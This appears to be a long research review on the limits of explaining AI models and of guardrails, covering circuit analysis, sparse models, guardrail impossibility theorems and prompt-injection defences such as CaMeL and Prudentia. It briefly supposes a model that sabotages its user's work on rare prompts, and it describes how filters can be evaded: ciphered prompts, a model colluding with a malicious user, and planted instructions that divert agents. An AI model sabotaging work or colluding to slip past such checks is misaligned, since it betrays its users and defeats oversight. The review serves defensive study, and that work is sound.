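Fair coin flips are as complex as an output can be, but "heads and tails are equally likely on every flip" completely and faithfully explains the best possible model of them. Under Suzuki and Wang's definition, this model performs poorly because its perplexity is enormous, even though no model could do better.

Suzuki and Wang anticipate part of this objection. They accept that the inequality would not constrain explanations if it used entropy (the average surprise of the best possible model) in place of complexity, because no model's average surprise can be lower than the entropy. But they prove that complexity can exceed entropy by any amount. Their example is like the task in the second row, where the correct output is always the same patternless string. The inequality does require a long explanation there, but the explanation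 is just "always print this" followed by the string.

Applying the inequality to many questions at once gives a stronger limit. Suppose a model has memorised the seven-digit phone numbers of a million people, and the numbers follow no pattern. Each answer contains only about 23 bits, so for any one question the inequality requires almost nothing. But an explanation of the whole model must also cover a request for all the numbers, and that answer contains about 23 million bits. Any model that gives all of them with confidence needs an explanation about that long. A different architecture or training method doesn't help, because the limit comes from the information the model has memorised.

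A model can avoid this trade-off if it looks up numbers in a directory that it receives as part of its input. The complexity of the answer given that input is then low, and "it finds the name and copies the number" can be a complete explanation. However, the model no longer works without the directory. This design also helps only with knowledge that can be moved into a database, and nobody knows how much of what a language model has learned can be.

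Suzuki and Wang do not calculate the complexity of any real task, and they accept that doing so is practically impossible. As evidence that language is complex in the relevant sense, they note that nobody produced good text by computer until very large models existed. That makes it plausible that no short program can produce good text, but it is not part of the proof.

### Leaving something out

Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. In the phone directory example, the explanation "It recites memorised phone numbers" leaves out the million numbers, which are nearly all the information, but almost nobody needs them to understand the model.

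Another option is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. If an operator uses the surrogate to make the decisions, a complete and faithful explanation may be possible, but performance is worse. If the original still makes the decisions, the surrogate explains them only as far as the two models agree.

Suzuki and Wang's inequality allows complete explanations of models that do simple tasks, so they go too far when they say that AI governance should assume explanations are always incomplete. They also leave open how short an explanation can be if it is only mostly faithful, which is the question that matters for analysing a model's internal circuits.

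Partial explanations carry a different risk, because someone has to choose what to leave out. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations, and worse to do so to hide undesirable features of the system. They also warn that people prefer simpler descriptions, so a developer who picks explanations by asking users which they like may end up with persuasive explanations instead of accurate ones.

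## Do circuit analysis and models built to be readable avoid the limit?

A circuit is a small set of a model's internal parts, and the connections between them, that supposedly produces one behaviour. It is a partial explanation that researchers can test by experiment. Circuits don't avoid the triangle, because the smaller ones have so far left out more of what the model does. Researchers have measured this trade-off and improved it a great deal by training models to be readable. But those models are small and need far more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability.

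### Three tests of a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small finishes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". The model gives the correct name a higher probability than the repeated name in 99.3% of such sentences.

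GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads for this task. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

To run the circuit on its own, they replaced the output of every other head with its average output on similar sentences about three unrelated people. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. They then measured how far the model's raw score for "Mary" exceeded its score for "John". The average difference in the full model is 3.56. They used it to define three tests:

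- Faithfulness: the circuit alone should do about as well as the full model. It fell short by 0.46, so it achieved 87% of the full model's performance.
- Completeness: the circuit and the full model should still perform alike after losing the same heads, whichever heads those are.
- Minimality: every head in the circuit should make a difference, at least once some of the others are gone. Each head changed the score by at least 1% of the original 3.56.

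Faithfulness in this sense only compares outputs, so a faithful circuit may not accurately describe what the model computes. Suppose a model contains two copies of the same mechanism, either of which can produce the right answer alone. A circuit with only one copy passes the faithfulness test. But removing that copy from both the circuit and the model breaks only the circuit, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

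GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues removed the main heads that copy the name, performance fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. They also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, but it did much worse on completeness tests, in which they removed random heads or whole groups of heads.

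The 26-head circuit also failed the hardest version of the completeness test. Its heads have about 67 million possible subsets, too many to test them all. Testing random subsets and whole groups revealed no problem, but a search that chose the most damaging heads one at a time found subsets where the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09.

Even this incomplete explanation led to a useful prediction. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should make it produce more errors. Adding a sentence that mentioned Mary again raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%. An extra mention of John had no such effect.

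### Finding the right circuit

Testing all 67 million subsets by brute force is slow, but that doesn't prove that no faster method exists. Some methods miss parts of a circuit simply because they use only one kind of experiment. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes parts that work like an OR gate, where either one is enough, from parts that work like an AND gate, where the model needs both. Disabling one part of an OR gate changes nothing, so experiments that only disable parts will miss it. Starting from a disabled model and restoring one part at a time reveals the OR gate but misses the AND gate. The paper combines both kinds of experiment with little extra computation.

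Automatic searches can also return a poor circuit when a better one of the same size exists. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), one search method was limited to 5% of GPT-2's connections on the Mary-and-John task. The circuit it found using ordinary two-person sentences had a faithfulness score of only 0.07 on those sentences. The circuit it found using sentences with added filler scored 0.33 on the ordinary sentences.

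In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that a circuit is rarely small, necessary for the behaviour and sufficient for it all at once. They say a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in behaviour. They attribute the difficulty to backup mechanisms and to mechanisms spread over many parts of a model.

### Attribution graphs and the unexplained remainder

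Attention heads are large parts that each do many jobs. Single neurons are smaller, but they also tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse dictionary is a long list of learned features, each ideally standing for one concept. It approximates the model's internal activity at any moment as a sum of a few of these features. Using more features at once reduces the error but gives people more to read.

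Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a dictionary that can stand in for a model's neurons. For an 18-layer test model, their largest dictionary had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active for each token. With the dictionary in place of the neurons, the model's top choice for the next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. (They had left out the easiest prompts.)

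Ameisen and colleagues explain a particular answer by drawing an attribution graph, which shows how the active features influenced each other and the output. They add "error nodes" to supply whatever the dictionary failed to reproduce. These make the graph's output match the model's exactly, but nobody can interpret them. On average, 80% of the influence on the graph's nodes, weighted by the nodes' importance, came from sources other than error nodes. The figure was 61% on a stricter measure that counts only paths from the prompt to the answer that avoid error nodes.

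A full graph can have millions of connections, so researchers remove the least influential parts. For one prompt about an acronym, this had the following effect:

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 99 nodes caused a drop of only 4 points, while removing the last 28 caused a drop of 12. A fairly short explanation can therefore capture most of what the graph shows, but a very short one leaves out a lot.

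Larger dictionaries leave less unexplained, but their features become narrower. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. People have to group such features by hand to get a simple explanation, which probably loses some information.

The average scores also hide failures on particular prompts. In one case, the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the graph's nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal. This matters for safety because attackers often use unusual text.

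The error nodes at least make that gap visible. The method has another gap that the completeness score doesn't capture. It takes as given which earlier words each attention head draws on. For example, when Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question, but not to any step that identified 1945 as correct.

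The dictionary may also reproduce the model's activity through steps that the model doesn't use. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a toy model with a known mechanism, using the same type of dictionary as Ameisen and colleagues. The dictionary could replace a computation that takes several steps with a sum of one-step computations, which matched the model's behaviour but was simpler than its actual mechanism.

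Building graphs from the model's own neurons avoids dictionary errors. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description as one common type of dictionary. But Ameisen and colleagues found their dictionaries clearly better than neurons, so it is not settled how much readability this option loses.

### Training a model to be readable

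Another option is to change the model instead of the explanation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI to write Python code with nearly all of their weights set to zero. After each training step, they zeroed all but the largest weights in each matrix. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages spreading a concept over many neurons.

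Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given level of performance. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well overall. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string.

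Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights waste most of that capacity. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised chips could not close it.

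For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. This tradeoff is not fixed, because a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has both smaller circuits and better predictions. Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale these models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

### Is a readable model its own explanation?

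The usual argument for models built to be readable is that they need no separate explanation. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) treat an inherently interpretable model as its own explanation, which makes the explanation automatically faithful and complete. But it may still not be simple, and they point out that one can ask how much effort it takes to understand, as with any other explanation.

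Nobody can read tens of millions of weights, so people read a circuit taken from the sparse model. That circuit is again a partial explanation, and it can be wrong. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then ran the same search on a nonsense task, where the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. By comparison, choosing the correct pronoun took about 10 nodes. If a search can find a circuit for a task the model never learned, finding a circuit is weak evidence that the model uses it.

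Another of Drori's tests showed that the search doesn't always find the same circuit. The model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", referring to the first person. In all the sentences used for the search, one person was male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the first name, or by looking at the second name and choosing the opposite gender. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target performance. Many of those 77 circuits were almost always wrong when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time.

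Drori blames the search method and doesn't conclude that sparse training is a mistake. In most of these experiments, Drori set the removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori thinks that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but even the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes instead of 10. So sparse models still have a trade-off between size and fidelity. A reply to Drori's post suggests testing circuits by removing subsets of the other nodes, either at random or chosen to be difficult, which would make it harder for a false circuit to pass.

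Gao and colleagues checked that removing a circuit ruins the model's performance on the task. But they acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. Among other things, this test requires a circuit to still work when the supposedly irrelevant nodes take any value they have in normal text, not just their average.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing a task in advance. They removed one nonzero weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. The rules worked reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have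 no short description that works.

### Has anyone done this at frontier scale?

As of late 2026, no one has avoided the limit with circuit analysis or models built to be readable. In November, Barez and colleagues still listed unstable training and scalability as the main limitations of weight-sparse training. They also listed scalability as a main limitation of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which replace each weight with a curve that people can plot and inspect.

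Some newer designs may give up less performance to make models readable. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons can be active at once instead of how many weights are nonzero. The model's neurons mostly respond to single concepts, and the paper finds that making the model moderately wider can compensate for extreme sparsity. Barez and colleagues describe work that makes the attention patterns of an already trained language model sparse while keeping its performance close to the original. This makes the attention patterns easier to read, but not the rest of the model.

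No one has proved that a readable frontier model must use 100 times as much compute as an ordinary one, so better engineering could reduce the difference. But the description-length argument still applies to any model that has memorised a great deal of patternless information. Gao and colleagues also accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

### Faithful enough for a purpose

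Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should measure how faithful an explanation method is, and say when that is enough to be useful, instead of applying an all-or-nothing standard. An explanation that simplifies a model loses information, so there will always be inputs on which the two differ. Under the all-or-nothing standard, researchers repeatedly declared a method unfaithful after finding a single counterexample.

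They suggest two ways to do this. One is to grade a method separately for each model and task, since it might work well for film reviews and badly for answering questions. The other is to identify the inputs for which an explanation can be trusted, even if it fails elsewhere. They also warn that claims of inherent interpretability need testing. Some researchers had regarded attention patterns as inherently interpretable, for example, until later work cast doubt on whether they reflect a model's reasoning.

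Jacovi and Goldberg left the exact measures to others. Barez and colleagues now propose scoring explanations separately on five things, including how much of the behaviour they cover, whether they stay the same when researchers repeat the analysis, and whether they help people predict what the model will do. This is useful because a circuit can do well on one and badly on another, as Drori's did.

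A high grade for an explanation can still be misleading when the harmful cases are rare. If a model sabotages its user's work on one prompt in 10,000, an explanation that is right on 99.9% of prompts could miss every instance of sabotage.

### An answer to one safety question

An overseer with one specific question can leave most of a model unexplained, because an explanation of deception, for example, doesn't have to cover grammar or geography. How far the triangle's limit still applies depends on the question.

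A partial explanation of a model can be enough to tell whether a particular mechanism contributed to a particular answer. An experimenter can change the mechanism and see whether the answer changes, without explaining the rest of the model.

Other questions can be answered without an explanation that people can read. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* trains a classifier to recognise mistakes in a model's reasoning from the structure of its attribution graphs. The classifier predicts errors well without anyone understanding the graphs. However, the patterns that indicate errors differ between types of task, so a classifier trained on one type may not work on another.

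Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse, readable model for a single topic, such as deception or refusals, alongside an ordinary model. "Bridges" would translate between the two models' internal activity. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the same change to a small ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. Building a single-topic model would require much less computing power than making a whole frontier model readable, but they have not yet tried the method on a safety question.

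The hardest question is whether anything in a model could ever cause a certain kind of harm. An explanation that answers it can ignore everything unrelated to that harm, but has to cover every mechanism that could cause it, on every input. An attribution graph that leaves 20% unexplained cannot rule out a harmful mechanism in that 20%, and a graph for one prompt reveals little about a mechanism that only a different prompt would trigger. Nobody has yet shown such an explanation of a frontier model that is both complete enough to trust and short enough to read.

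## Can a guardrail block every harmful output and pass every harmless one?

A guardrail only has to stop harmful outputs and let harmless ones through, without explaining the model behind it. Researchers have used topology, the theory of computation and cryptography to prove several limits on how well a guardrail can do this. These proofs concern perfect performance or specially constructed cases, so none shows that ordinary guardrails must fail often. Some newer designs avoid the problem by controlling what text can cause instead of judging whether it is harmful. Systems that use these designs tend to complete fewer tasks, although the drop is much smaller in later versions.

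### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt and colleagues study wrappers, which rewrite each prompt before the model receives it. Every prompt has a harm score, which measures how far the model's response departs from acceptable behaviour. A prompt is safe if its score is below a chosen threshold and unsafe if its score is above it. The theorem is that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

- Continuous: a small enough change to the prompt makes only a small change to the rewritten version.
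- Utility-preserving: the wrapper leaves every safe prompt exactly as it was.
- Complete: after rewriting, every prompt scores strictly below the threshold.

The theorem also assumes that the harm score is continuous, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it forms a single piece. The proof is short:

1. Because the space is a single piece, the safe prompts come arbitrarily close to some prompt z that is not itself safe.
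2. Prompts just next to z score below the threshold, so z cannot score above it. Since z is not safe, it scores exactly the threshold.
3. The wrapper leaves those neighbouring safe prompts unchanged. By continuity, it must leave z unchanged too.
4. After rewriting, z still scores exactly the threshold, which is not strictly below it. The wrapper is therefore not complete.

This does not prove that some harmful prompts always get through. Suppose prompts are points on a line, a prompt's harm score is its position, and the threshold is 0. A wrapper replaces each prompt x with the smaller of x and 0, so −3 stays at −3 and 5 becomes 0. This wrapper is continuous, changes no safe prompt and lets nothing above the threshold through. It fails the theorem's test only because some rewritten prompts score exactly 0.

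So the basic theorem depends on the words "strictly below". Bhatt and colleagues accept that the result is harmless if the model's behaviour at the threshold is benign, and they advise developers to choose such a threshold.

A builder who wants every score strictly below the threshold can also get that here with a small change. Replacing x with the smaller of x and −0.01 puts every score under 0. Among safe prompts, it changes only the scores between −0.01 and 0. Bhatt and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for this case. If a wrapper changes the scores of safe prompts by at most ε, at least one rewritten prompt must score no lower than the threshold minus ε. Every prompt can still end up safe.

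A line is an unusually easy case. Suppose instead that the prompts fill a flat disc, with the unsafe ones forming a region surrounded by safe ones. The no-retraction theorem, a classical result in topology, shows that no continuous wrapper can leave every safe prompt unchanged and let nothing above the threshold through. The wrapper would have to push the unsafe region out to its edge without tearing the region or moving the edge. Nobody has shown which shape the space of real prompts resembles.

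### The region that stays unsafe

Bhatt and colleagues prove a stronger theorem, in which a whole region of prompts stays above the threshold. It uses two numbers, K and ℓ. K is the largest factor by which the wrapper can stretch the distance between two prompts, so prompts a distance d apart end up at most K × d apart. ℓ is the most that the harm score changes per unit of distance that the wrapper moves a prompt.

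Take an unsafe prompt at distance d from z, the threshold prompt that the wrapper leaves in place:

1. After rewriting, the prompt is at most K × d from z, because z has not moved.
2. The wrapper has therefore moved the prompt by at most (K + 1) × d.
3. This lowers its harm score by at most ℓ × (K + 1) × d.

The prompt stays unsafe if its score exceeds the threshold by more than that. Harm must therefore rise steeply moving away from z, by more than ℓ × (K + 1) per unit of distance.

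No prompt in the example on the line meets this condition. The wrapper never increases the distance between prompts, so K is 1. Moving a prompt from x to 0 lowers its score by 1 per unit of distance, so ℓ is also 1. Under the condition, an unsafe prompt at x would stay unsafe if x were greater than 2x, which is impossible for a positive number.

The region is empty whenever ℓ equals the steepest slope of the harm score anywhere, so the theorem applies only to wrappers that move prompts in directions where harm changes slowly. If harm rises by 5 per unit to the north, and a wrapper moves prompts mostly east, lowering harm by only 1 per unit, then with K = 1 it can offset at most 2 of the 5. The theorem would not apply to a wrapper that moved prompts south.

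### Guardrails that refuse

A classifier that refuses suspicious prompts is not continuous, so neither theorem applies to it. Suppose harm scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5. The guardrail passes every prompt that scores below 0.5 and replaces every other prompt with one fixed, harmless prompt that scores 0. A prompt that scores 0.499 is left unchanged, while a very similar prompt that scores 0.5 is replaced. This guardrail is complete and leaves every safe prompt alone. It sacrifices only continuity, and few users would mind.

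Bhatt and colleagues list this exclusion themselves, along with several others:

- safety training and changes to the model's architecture
- hard blocklists and classifiers that give a yes-or-no verdict
- filters on the model's output, combinations of several defences, and human review
- systems that adjust their threshold
- systems with several components that can reject or redirect a prompt

This list conflicts with the paper's introduction, which gives input classifiers, output filters and rewriting pipelines as examples of the structure being studied. Of the three, only rewriting pipelines clearly remain examples.

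Another difficulty is that real prompts don't form a connected space, because they are strings of tokens with gaps between them. Bhatt and colleagues fill the gaps with a continuous surface that passes through the measured scores. The theorem holds for that surface, but the prompt z might lie in a gap, where it matches nothing a user could type.

Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, which doesn't require continuity. If a guardrail leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every result safe, it must give the same output for at least two different prompts, because each unsafe prompt becomes a safe prompt that the guardrail also leaves unchanged. But they acknowledge that a guardrail is supposed to work this way. The model receives only the rewritten prompt, which doesn't show whether the original was an attack, so attacks must be logged before the rewrite.

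### Tests and a computer-checked proof

Bhatt and colleagues compared their theory with earlier measurements of three models. Those measurements scored prompts on a grid that varied two aspects of their wording. Unsafe regions covered 94% of the grid for Llama-3-8B and 64% for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5-Mini never scored above 0.5, so it had no unsafe prompts at that threshold and the theorems didn't apply.

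For Llama, they imagined a wrapper that moves each unsafe prompt to the nearest safe one, but did not test it. They estimated that harm rises by about 5 per unit at the steepest crossing, that ℓ is about 1 and that K is 1, which would satisfy the steepness condition. The estimate of ℓ is doubtful because, on a smooth surface, the shortest path from an unsafe prompt to a safe one crosses the boundary at a right angle, which is also the direction in which harm falls fastest. Near the steepest crossing, this wrapper would therefore lower harm by about 5 per unit, and the condition would fail.

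They also collected new scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 66 of 82 grid cells unsafe, and applied several wrappers to the grid:

| What the wrapper does | Unsafe cells the theorem predicts | Cells still unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 66 |
| Moves prompts by at most 1 grid step | No prediction | 55 |
| Moves prompts by at most 3 grid steps | No prediction | 29 |
| Moves prompts by at most 8 grid steps | No prediction | 0 |
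| Moves prompts almost sideways | 3 | 68 |

The last wrapper moved prompts at 89.5 degrees to the direction in which harm falls fastest. Its counts come from a smoothed version of the scores. It is the only wrapper in these tests that both moved prompts and met the steepness condition. Nobody trying to reduce harm would design a wrapper like this. The wrapper that could move prompts by up to eight steps left nothing unsafe.

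Bhatt and colleagues verified about 350 theorems with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. This is good evidence that their conclusions follow from their assumptions, but no evidence that real guardrails meet those assumptions, or even that anything could.

One of the checked files shows how large that gap can be. It contains an earlier version of the theorem about unsafe regions, which used the steepest slope of the harm score anywhere in place of ℓ. A prompt could be in the region only if harm rose faster than its own steepest slope, which is impossible, so the region was always empty. Lean correctly accepted the theorem, because the claim that every prompt in the region stays unsafe is true when the region contains no prompts. Bhatt and colleagues describe this version as empty for surfaces that are equally steep in every direction, and their later version uses ℓ.

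### When does a perfect guard exist?

The Defense Trilemma lets a wrapper depend on the exact harm score of every prompt, but in practice recognising harm is the hard part. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) examines when a program can recognise harm without mistakes. Its guard reads a prompt and the model's output, and always decides whether to block or pass the output. A policy is the exact set of forbidden outputs.

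If the model can produce every finite string of text, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can correctly classify every string as forbidden or allowed.

If an algorithm can decide whether the policy forbids any given string, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, a perfect guard provides such an algorithm. To check a string, one can run the model on every prompt with every possible set of random choices, one after another, until it produces that string, and then see whether the guard blocks it.

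If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would make it perfect, which undecidability rules out. So a guard that never lets a forbidden output through must block infinitely many permitted ones.

Which policies are decidable depends on what they forbid:

| Forbidden outputs | Does a perfect guard exist? |
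|---|---|
| Text that contains a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
| False statements of arithmetic | No |
| Programs that ever perform a certain harmful action | No |
| Programs that perform the action within their first 1,000 steps | Yes, because the guard can run them that far |

The third row is a form of Rice's theorem. Amer and colleagues prove a similar result for messages that lead their recipient to do harm, but only for an idealised recipient that carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They point out that the theorem is not about persuading people.

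Real models have a maximum output length, so the number of possible outputs is finite and a perfect guard always exists. It could be a list of the forbidden outputs. But even for outputs of 1,000 tokens, there are far too many possibilities to sort into harmful and harmless. If the policy is undecidable for outputs of unlimited length, no single method can build the right guard for every maximum length. A compact guard for one particular length may still exist, but the theorem doesn't show whether it does or how much compute it would need.

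A guard can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them very rarely. For any pattern of use, some finite list of outputs accounts for more than 99.9% of what the model produces. A guard that passes the permitted outputs on this list and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden output through, and it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of the model's outputs. Someone would have to sort the list correctly into permitted and forbidden outputs, which may be impractical, but no theorem sets a minimum average error rate.

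A low average error rate doesn't help much against attackers, who look for the cases the guard gets wrong. Amer and colleagues calculate a minimum expected loss per use by multiplying the share of uses that come from attackers, their success rate and the damage from each success. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds 5% of the time and causes $1 million of damage, the expected loss is at least $50 per use, however rarely the guard makes mistakes in ordinary use. They recommend that a policy based on meaning or effects specify a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the expected attacker, rather than an absolute ban.

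Perfect enforcement is sometimes possible at the point where a program acts. A monitor that checks each action just before it happens can stop every file deletion without interrupting programs that delete nothing, even though no guard can always determine from a program's code whether it will ever delete a file. The monitor needs an exact list of harmful actions and the power to stop each one. It doesn't help when the harm is in the content of an ordinary action, such as sending an email, because blocking that harm again requires judging the text.

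### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A perfect guardrail could exist but take too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* studies this problem using cryptography. Its main theorem concerns prompts that a model can decipher but a filter with a much shorter running time cannot. The theorem requires the filter to have less computing power than the model.

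The paper gives two reasons for assuming that the filter is less capable than the model. A developer could use an equally capable filter in place of the model, and someone would also have to check that the filter itself was aligned. These are good reasons to expect weak filters in most products, but they are less convincing for high-stakes uses, where a developer might pay to run a second model of the same size on every request.

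The paper also proves that stronger filters have limits. Under standard assumptions about encryption, no polynomial-time filter can recognise a malicious user's prompts if the model secretly cooperates with that user. The results also extend to filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, under an assumption about watermarks that survive the rewriting.

Filters that read the model's answers face a limit too, even if they have more computing time than the model. For every model, there is a second model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's harmless ones. The proof uses a standard designed so that judging an answer takes a calculation far too long for the filter. The theorem shows that such cases can exist, but it gives no reason to think ordinary harmful text is among them.

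The paper concedes that its models behave in contrived ways, but argues that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. Its example is a 2016 theft in which an apparently theoretical flaw was used to take more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a sensible reason not to rely on filters alone, but the paper's conclusion that safety cannot come from filters outside the model goes further than its theorems. They show that some models would defeat such filters, but not that any particular trained model does.

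The theorems also exclude filters that can see inside the model, such as the activation probes in Anthropic's newest classifiers.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

A system doesn't need to recognise a malicious instruction if the instruction has no way to take effect. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, applies this idea to prompt injection in AI agents. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

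1. A privileged model sees only the user's request, which the system trusts. It writes a plan as a short program.
2. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as emails and web pages. It has no access to tools and can only return pieces of information.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each piece of information with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or refuses the call.

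Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a set of messages and send him the time of a meeting. Nothing in the messages can add a step to the agent's plan. Untrusted text can at most change the address that the quarantined model returns, and a policy can refuse to send anything to an address from an untrusted source. But the policy also refuses when that address is genuine, so such designs fail some harmless tasks.

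CaMeL refuses a step only when the plan reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it runs, which can enforce rules that span many steps, such as "never disconnect a computer from the network without approval". If the plan breaks a rule, the check returns an example of the violation, which the privileged model uses to repair the plan. The check treats loops cautiously, giving up some completeness to stay sound, so it catches potential violations but sometimes rejects a safe plan.

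### What the separation costs

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured this cost by rerunning CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, three times each. They compared it with their own agent, Randori, which tracks the same kinds of label. These are the combined results for the two models that they tried with both agents:

| Agent | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that failed |
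|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66 of 96 | 617 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 36 of 96 | 588 of 588 |
| Randori, checks always on | 67 of 96 | 862 of 864 |

Keeping untrusted text away from the planner was enough to stop over 99% of these attacks. Turning on CaMeL's policy checks stopped the rest but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The checks may still be worth having, because they also apply to attacks outside the benchmark. With only 16 different tasks, each model's completion rate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

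Randori avoids most of the loss through endorsement, in which the planner can mark certain outside information as acceptable to act on before seeing any untrusted text. Without endorsement, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. Endorsement also explains both successful attacks, which happened on a single task where the user had told the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a file. A label can record that the instructions came from the file, but not whether they are the ones the user expected. Garby and colleagues note that four independently built systems have trouble with the same kinds of case.

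Randori runs on an interpreter that Garby and colleagues verified in Lean. The theorems are about the program that calls the model, so the real system has fewer ways to differ from what was proved than with the Defense Trilemma. The remaining assumptions are that developers label each data source correctly and place a check at every sensitive tool.

### Is the comparison fair?

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that designs of this type have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that this comparison is unfair because an agent without such protection normally has to ask a person before it does anything consequential, and the usual benchmarks ignore those interruptions.

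Using the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks without any human approval. Adding labels and policy checks raised this to 35.5%, because the agent needed approval only when an action broke a policy. FIDES, an earlier Microsoft design that also hides untrusted text from the planner, reached 50.1%. Prudentia, a new version that gives the planner the policies so that it can plan around them, reached 59.1%.

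Prudentia can also prompt a person to endorse a piece of text. If an email lists ten things to do, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks, slightly fewer than FIDES at 75.7%, but it needed about half as many approvals.

Some tasks involve no trade-off. Kolluri and colleagues tested agents that comment or vote on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit, where the content of other people's posts doesn't affect what the agent should do. Planted instructions diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent in every comparison, partly because the planted text didn't distract it.

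The loss of usefulness is greatest when the right next step depends on untrusted text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents are useful largely because they can act on new information, so a strict rule against following any instruction found in data would rule out many tasks. Under a more flexible rule, the system has to identify the instructions in the data and decide which to follow, so it can make mistakes again. For similar reasons, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) predicts that separation will prevent many prompt injections but not all of them.

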